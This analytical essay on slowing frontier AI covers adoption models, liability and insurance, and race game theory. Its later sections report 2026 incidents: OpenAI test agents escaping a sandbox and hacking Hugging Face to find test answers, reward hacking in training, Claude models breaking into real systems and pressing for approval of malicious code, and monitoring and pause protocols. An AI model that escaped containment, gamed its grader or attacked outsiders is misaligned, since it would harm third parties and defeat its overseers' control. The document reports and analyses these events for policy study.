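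A sector should switch once the extra output it would get right away is greater than the expected loss from a disaster:

*extra output > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck*

Here *μ* is the current chance that the disaster exists, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. If *η* is one half, their product starts at 0.5 percent a year and falls to about 0.2 percent after 20 years. The loss is the value of the old technology's output for all future years, plus the continuing damage, minus whatever the new technology still produces. As *μ* falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass the test. Sectors with the least potential damage adopt it first, and adoption speeds up later, when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

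Acemoglu and Lensman model a new technology whose disasters can cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output. If the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60, partly because the damage from disasters also grows faster. In addition, when output is growing quickly, most of its value lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses a relatively small part of the total. The faster-improving technology should still reach the safest sectors sooner, because it becomes worth having earlier, but it should reach the more dangerous ones later.

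In this model, private firms adopt AI too fast because they apply the same test but leave out damage that falls on others. If a disaster in a sector would do damage worth three times the sector's output, the sector should adopt AI after about 35 years under the formula, at the slower rate of improvement. A firm that expected to bear damage of only 1.7 times its output would adopt it after about 27 years. Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct both errors. A single tax rate for the whole economy could slow adoption but not change the order.

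These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the new one as soon as it was better. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They also find that if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-improving technology should spread more quickly rather than more slowly.

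The model assumes that people learn about a technology at the same rate whether one sector uses it or all of them do. This is especially doubtful for AI, since many of a chatbot's flaws came to light only because millions of people used it. If use teaches more than waiting, society should try the technology early in a few places where mistakes do little harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. They find that the best policy, judged by its worst case, is a limit on how far a company may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The limit restrains companies that want to go too fast. A company may choose to stay below the limit because it has seen worrying evidence of its own or is waiting for more evidence, and its caution also benefits everyone else.

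That result holds for companies that gain relatively more from success than they lose from failure. A company in the position Nordhaus describes, with a tiny share of the benefits and a larger share of the harm, may go too slowly, and a speed limit would not make it go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also study only one company and one regulator, so they leave out competition, which may push companies to go even faster.

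Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports slowing the use of AI better than it supports slowing its development. In the model, the technology improves at a fixed rate however many sectors adopt it, and it damages only the sectors that use it. A hospital that avoids AI is therefore safe in the model, but in reality someone could still attack its computers with a stolen AI system. The model also requires the technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 percent a year in the example. Otherwise the value of future output becomes infinite and the calculation no longer works. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to bring much faster growth therefore cannot use the 40-to-60-year figures as a timetable.

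### When the harm is larger than the company

The developer in the worked example releases its model because it could pay for only a quarter of the disaster. Lawyers call someone in this position judgment-proof, since a court can order them to pay but nobody can collect the full amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm has no more reason to take care than if the harm were $30,000. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on its safety.

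Once an accident does enough damage to bankrupt a company, any further damage costs the company nothing. For the developer with $500 billion, an accident that does $10 trillion of damage is no worse financially than one that does $600 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. The developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll could have been higher.

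How much a company's limited assets weaken its incentive to take care depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that limited assets weaken negligence rules less, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability. If a court would count the extra year of testing as reasonable care, the developer would save its whole $10 billion of expected liability by waiting, instead of half. That equals the profit it would give up, so it would wait if it were slightly richer. But this works only if the court knows how much testing is enough, and there is no agreed standard for frontier AI.

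Insurance could make more money available to compensate victims, but companies with limited assets have a reason not to buy it. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which Shavell found works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge them accordingly. If insurers can't, customers may become less careful because their own money is no longer at risk.

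### Could courts and insurers do the job?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI should be governed mainly through tort law, which lets people sue for harm. One obstacle is the judgment-proof problem: nobody can collect from a company after a catastrophe that bankrupts it or brings down the courts. Weil would therefore have courts make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong, through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

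Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. The drug badly injures 100 of them, and ordinary damages of $100,000 each come to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. It adds that amount to the award, so each injured patient receives another $20 million. A company that expects such awards has a reason to fix deception before it appears in a more dangerous setting.

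This works only if near misses happen and reach a court. If only one in ten releases with this level of risk led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect on a company's decisions. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the drug trial the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil wants legislators to change these rules. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

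Weil also prefers strict liability to negligence. A negligence rule would push developers to adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that had to pay for any harm would have a reason to look for new methods. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers pay for disasters regardless of fault, for example if their AI killed at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. They could not argue in defence that the AI had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, each could be liable for the full amount, which would give victims more assets to claim against. The bill would exempt others, such as suppliers of data, tools and computing power.

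However, the bill would not require developers to carry insurance, so they could still cause more harm than they could pay for. It also would not cover Weil's drug trial, because 100 injuries is below its threshold of 500. Victims could still sue under other laws, but the bill focuses on disasters, where collecting compensation is hardest.

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause can lead them to wait too long if they keep few of the benefits. If the developer in the worked example could pay the full $2,000 billion, waiting would save it $20 billion in expected liability, so it would wait. That is the wrong choice in the version where an early release is worth $25 billion to society. Weil proposes rewarding the benefits separately, through subsidies or prizes. If the government paid the developer for the $15 billion of value to users, the developer's gains and losses would match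 society's. Weil thinks this is better than letting companies avoid paying for their risks, which also subsidizes them but rewards dangerous and safe projects alike. But the government would have to measure the benefits as well as the risks.

These examples also show that liability can slow AI. Each company would delay a release when it expected the damages to exceed the profits, rather than follow a pace set by the government. Safe products could go ahead without waiting for dangerous ones. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans) models two competing technologies and finds that liability after the fact does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, though the best choice depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

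Compulsory insurance could slow releases more abruptly. Weil would require developers to carry more cover as their models became more dangerous, or to hold enough capital to insure themselves. A developer that could do neither could not release the model. Insurers now offer very little cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, less than a thousandth of what the developer in the worked example could pay. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A strict requirement could therefore work much like a ban on some models until insurers offered more cover or developers raised the capital themselves.

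Insurers have good reasons to hold back from covering AI. They normally rely on accidents happening independently, so that many customers' premiums pay for the few who suffer a loss. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one flaw could harm all of them at once. CSIS, a Washington research center, adds that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether their safeguards exist. Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance could make companies less careful in this situation. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies share the risk through a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Competitors would probably be better than an ordinary insurer at spotting poor safety work, and they would have money at stake. But a few companies building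 similar systems can't spread a catastrophic loss very far.

The US government dealt with a comparable problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to buy insurance up to a limit and capped their liability there. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar government backstop for AI, mainly so that fear of uninsurable losses does not stop businesses from adopting AI. Weil opposes this model because developers would no longer bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A backstop can ensure that victims are paid, but it gives developers less reason to prevent harm. If the law capped the liability of the developer in the worked example at $50 billion, waiting a year would save it only half a billion dollars.

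Amodei takes a position between these views. He opposes any weakening of existing liability and says a company should not escape it just by complying with AI regulation. But he would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care" (quoted by Mowshowitz) and would divide responsibility according to fault. This negligence standard would expose Anthropic to fewer claims than the strict liability that Weil and the Future of Life Institute want.

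The gaps Weil lists in his own plan give some support to Amodei's view that liability is needed but not enough. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his plan would fail for dangers that give no warning, because there would be no near misses to take to court. A company could also move abroad, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Some harm is too indirect for any court to assign. If a company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and a competitor then cuts corners to stay ahead, victims of the resulting accident could not realistically sue the company that published the research.

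## Why can't one cautious company slow down alone?

Even a company that had to pay for every accident it caused could lose by slowing down, because its rivals might take its customers. Its best choice depends on theirs, which is what economists mean by a game. In some games, the players will hold back only if there is a rule with penalties, while in others good information about each other is enough.

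### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

In an invented example, companies A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same pace, each gets $50 billion. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing can also cause a disaster that wipes out both companies, but there is no disaster if both slow down. In the lower-risk version, the chance of disaster is 10 percent if one company races and 20 percent if both do. In the higher-risk version, the chances are 40 and 50 percent. The table gives A's share of the market multiplied by the chance that it survives, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

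| A's choice | Lower risk, B slows down | Lower risk, B races | Higher risk, B slows down | Higher risk, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $50 billion | $18 billion | $50 billion | $12 billion |
| Race | $72 billion | $40 billion | $48 billion | $25 billion |

At the lower risk, A earns $22 billion more by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get $40 billion each, although they would get $50 billion each if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because A would still gain $22 billion by breaking its promise. A fine of more than $22 billion for racing would solve the problem, or more than $44 billion if inspectors caught only half the violations.

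At the higher risk, A still prefers to race if B races, but it prefers to slow down if B slows down. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither company has to be punished for racing, but each has to be confident that the other will slow down. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is at least 87 percent likely to do the same. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, might give A enough confidence by confirming that B is slowing down.

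Axios called the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favor racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) see it this way, and disputes their view. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in the racer's own interest.

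We can't tell from the companies' statements whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has offered to slow down if others verifiably did so, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* contrasts with a unilateral pledge. That offer fits a coordination game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely make it too, since it also prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, the company would speed up once it had confirmed that its rivals had slowed and it could pull ahead without a penalty, whereas in a coordination game it would stay slow. Schulman, of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. That is valuable if doubt about the others is the only obstacle to slowing down,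 but much less so if each lab would race anyway.

Someone who thinks the risk is small may see no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 2 points each per round, while two who both develop it safely earn 1 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A player therefore earns more in each round by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and both earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. But the risk of losing everything builds up over the race. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two safe players can expect to earn more than two unsafe ones, even though unsafe play remains tempting in each round.

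### Does it help to know how close rivals are?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team whose capability minus its safety level is highest wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

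How much safety the teams give up also depends on *μ* and on their enmity, *e*, which is how much they mind losing. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. If there are *n* teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions, but five choose a safety level of only 0.4. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

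| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams generally make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge of one another's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but they seldom win. Extra teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough to winning, because a weak team is less likely to win. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and halving it would cut the risk with five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 percent.

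Anthropic behaved like the leader in this model when it weakened its safety promise in February 2026, making its caution depend partly on its lead. According to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*, the company would stop withholding potentially dangerous models once competitors had nearly caught up.

These results complicate the case for companies publishing data on their progress. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wants more openness about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. A leader that learned from such data that it was only slightly ahead might cut its safety work. But the teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other, so they can't use the information to hold anyone to a bargain. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make agreements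 harder to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the companies' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability gets ahead of it. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster and find two thresholds:

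- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a safe pace.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace can last, and a race in which both always go at top speed can't.

Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible. The lower threshold is the extra profit growth both companies get from racing together, and the upper is the extra growth a company gives up by slowing while its rival races. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a danger of 0.9, the leader slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. Slowing reduces the value of the leader's future profits by only about 1.5 percent, but a company that cares only about profit would still refuse to do it. If the rival were ready to slow once it caught up, the leader's slowdown would lead to lasting safety and higher profits for both.

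In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a company can race for six months before anyone notices, while its rival keeps pace with safety research and moves half as fast. By the time the rival responds, the first company has a lead worth three months of racing. Between the thresholds, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if they detect racing quickly enough. Evaluators could help by confirming that each company is keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how close the companies are to one another. That would give the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model the assurance they need while avoiding some of the danger in the 2013 model.

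### What one company's restraint achieves

The July signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for making it hard to slow down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong that pressure could be. In its scenario, three equal labs each put half their computing power into research on new capabilities. They go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that bound all three and maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If only one lab adopted the same limit, its rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance would fall to 57 percent. One lab acting alone would therefore achieve about 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

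Gan also calculates how much safety a month of delay must provide for a lab to accept it. Labs acting together would accept another month if it cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percent. A racing lab would want a cut of 8.3 percent, mostly because it fears losing the market. But Gan set that fear at the strength needed to make the labs race as fast as the example requires, so the figure shows what could explain such a race, not how afraid real companies are. The 75 percent is also an assumption, borrowed from AI Futures Project. At 25 percent, a racing lab would want a cut of 1.7 percent, still almost seven times what the labs would accept together.

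In the main version of Gan's model, competition gets worse as the number of labs grows. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in as much as they can. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each can expect to lose from reaching AGI.

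*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that, even without greed or fear of rivals, a group whose members care only about the common good can act too often. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone. Suppose five companies have each built a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 percent.

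If one company withdraws, the chance of a mistaken release falls only to 34 percent. The company that withdraws is also likely to be the most careful. If its own chance of error was 2 percent rather than 10, its withdrawal would lower the total only from 36 to 34 percent. Requiring three of the five companies to agree before anyone could release the model would reduce the chance to less than 1 percent, provided that their errors were independent. They may not be, because companies that rely on the same tests may all make the same mistake.

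Requiring all five companies to approve a release can also block safe models. If each company had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block it 41 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. The earlier calculation with five companies assumes that the model is dangerous, so it can't be used to determine how often companies should be free to act without the others' consent.

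Gan's results partly support Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would mainly change who was in front. In Gan's model, a common rule would do far more, but one lab's pause would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, which is a large reduction. However, the model assumes that all labs are equally dangerous. If the new front-runner were less careful than Anthropic, the pause would help less or could even do harm. OpenAI gave a different reason in June, saying that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a good argument against one lab setting everyone's pace, but a lab that slows only its own work doesn't do that.

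### Can a careful leader pull the others up?

Amodei's "race to the top" is a reason for a careful company to stay in front. Rivals can copy its safety methods once they are published, and they risk losing customers and recruits if they don't. In the payoff table, A would slow down even in the prisoner's dilemma if its reputation for slowing down brought in more than the $22 billion it gave up. Amodei admits that a leader has more influence over the others but also "accelerates the field" by being ahead.

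There is some evidence that companies copy safety practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind, in September 2023, and more than 16 frontier companies later committed to safety plans. But they did so before an international summit in Paris, so government pressure may explain some of it. Seventeen days after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, it and five other AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, however, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

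Both examples involve practices that companies can adopt without giving up much of their lead. Recruits may admire a company for letting evaluators in and still want to work on the most capable model. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. He also worries that applicants praise a practice partly to show that they will fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

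### Could they slow down now anyway?

Sacks made the opposite argument when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The lower-risk example gives him some support. Racing earns A an extra $22 billion but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whatever B does. If A also counted the harm to everyone else, it should slow down alone whenever it expected a disaster to do them more than $220 billion of harm. Companies that warn of human extinction presumably expect a disaster to do far more harm than that.

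The answer changes if B would cause most of the danger anyway. Suppose that when B races, A's slowdown reduces the chance of disaster only from 20 to 19 percent. Then A should slow down only if the harm to others would exceed about $2,400 billion. If a more reckless company took A's place at the front, slowing down might make a disaster more likely, and then concern for other people, however great, would not justify it. So a company could believe its own warnings and still refuse the dare. Berkowitz describes Sacks as among those who argue that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up, and that risk would itself give a sincere company a reason to refuse.

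A company can claim, without offering any evidence, that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. OpenAI's halt to training after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's postponement of a training run until January offer a chance to test that claim. If rivals put more computing power into research during those weeks, or brought releases forward, that would support the companies' fear of acting alone. If rivals kept to their plans, a slowdown would at least reduce the danger from the company that made it. If they slowed down too, Amodei would have better evidence for a race to the top than any safety plan provides. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down depending on how large the prize for leading is. Companies don't usually publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders would need evaluators to report it. Even then, two short delays may be too few to separate rivals'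 reactions from plans they had already made.

Evidence about the companies just behind the leader would help too. If they test their models as thoroughly as the leader does and have serious incidents no more often, one of them taking the lead would be less alarming and the case for slowing alone would be stronger. The best test of the race to the top would be a practice that clearly delays a company's models, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research. If rivals adopted it before any government asked them to, that would be hard to explain as a token gesture.

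## What harm has reached outsiders, and how did the companies respond?

The best-documented harm to outsiders in 2026 came from tests rather than products. AI companies were testing models for hacking ability, and the models broke into the computers of organizations that had no part in the tests. These cases are relevant to premise 1, and how the companies behaved before and afterward is relevant to premise 2.

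### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which draws on METR's investigation.

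Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models its users download. It was still checking whether the agents had seen any customer or partner data.

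The agents broke into a workspace on Modal Labs' cloud platform and attacked Hugging Face from there, according to Reuters' reporting in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*. Early reports named Modal as a second victim, but the workspace belonged to one of its customers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Modal said its own platform was not breached. OpenAI says the agents got into four accounts on four outside services, and that in two of them they only read data.

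Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Neither company's account of the incident includes a cost estimate. The costs look modest, but they fell on people who had no say in OpenAI's test. AI safeguards can also hinder outsiders. The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model instead.

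### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. About two months before it disclosed the incident, one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

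Two employees had also emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29, describes the exchange. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its research, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

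These emails are the most direct evidence for premise 2 in the record so far. The game theory in the previous section predicts that companies will trade safety for speed, and here executives gave the release schedule as their reason for doing so. The employees had complained specifically about the monitoring of tests, which is what failed. Their warning is therefore less likely to have been a lucky guess, although large companies receive many warnings and reporters write about the ones that come true.

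OpenAI's training may have made matters worse. The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. During one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work, and sometimes earned rewards for doing so. In one case of what researchers call reward hacking, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task.

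Accounts differ on who noticed the attack first. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realize the models had broken out again until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. Both could be true if the team saw something odd without understanding it. Either way, Hugging Face was already containing the attack when OpenAI got in touch.

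OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, as well as the events of July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, when agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own systems and then gained administrator access to part of its cloud. For those periods, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account and on what employees told reporters.

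### OpenAI's partial halt

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold while it looked for evidence that the model would behave. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a serious violation and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, staff are supposed to pause the work.

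The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI is preparing for a trillion-dollar stock market listing and can easily afford that. The lost time may matter more to the company, though it kept working on its products and other research throughout.

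The incident was only one reason for the halt. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety plan. The company delayed the model, but released it as GPT-6 Astra in early September. In late September, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release the follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra.

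Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but wanted companies to slow down in a predictable way that others could verify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes him as saying that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing". OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to keep running and when it was safe to resume. That may have been the right response to an emergency, but outsiders could not check whether two weeks was enough.

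That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the break-in. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up and to work with outside experts. The reason for the dismissals is disputed, and the letter gives the researchers' side. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, OpenAI has discouraged the kind of internal warning that it failed to act on before July.

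### Milder incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes each case. Meta found a similar case, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another from its own testing.

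| Model | Outsiders involved | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Owners of 15 computers, including a security company | Published malicious software for about an hour, stole the security company's credentials and used them |
| Anthropic research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into an application, then stopped on concluding that the target was real |
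| Meta model | A company with the same name as a fictional target | Broke into the company's systems |
| Claude Mythos 5, in the UK institute's test | The maintainer of a real software project | Submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press for its approval |

Most of these cases are milder than OpenAI's in more than the amount of damage. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude had some reason to think its targets were part of the exercise. A contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake. The UK institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose and found no resulting harm. Irregular also ran the test in which Meta's model got out, so one tester's mistakes can affect several companies.

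Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusion when the company contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest incident was in April, so outsiders went without a warning for up to three months. But Anthropic did search for incidents, at some risk to its reputation, and it stopped all its hacking tests the day it found suspicious records.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, still blamed operational security, but also two alignment problems. The models had convinced themselves that real systems were simulated, and they had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. Opus 4.7, for example, recognized that the target was real in all four of its runs but continued.

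On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had incidents of its own to deal with and may well have paused anyway, so the overlap between the two pauses isn't strong evidence that one company's slowdown encourages others to slow down.

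The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor is that in April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and allowed those back only after staff had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. No law or public scandal forced it to do this. But it had let task production get ahead of its checks in the first place, and reviewers sometimes dismissed good warnings as false alarms.

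Anthropic then ran an experiment to see how much this kind of care matters. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out, attacked simulated outside companies and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. If the result carries over to real use, a company that rushes its checks of training tasks creates more danger for everyone else. Anthropic adds that flawed tasks are not the only cause of such behavior.

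### Harm to chatbot users

The worst injuries blamed on a frontier company involve an ordinary product, ChatGPT. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They accuse the company of presenting the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with the states.

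These are allegations, and even if all of them are true, we can't tell from a list of injuries how often ChatGPT harms people. They also only partly fit premise 1, because ChatGPT's users are not outsiders in the sense of this argument, although grieving families and people attacked by users are. Children are harder to classify, since they may use a product without being able to judge its risks.

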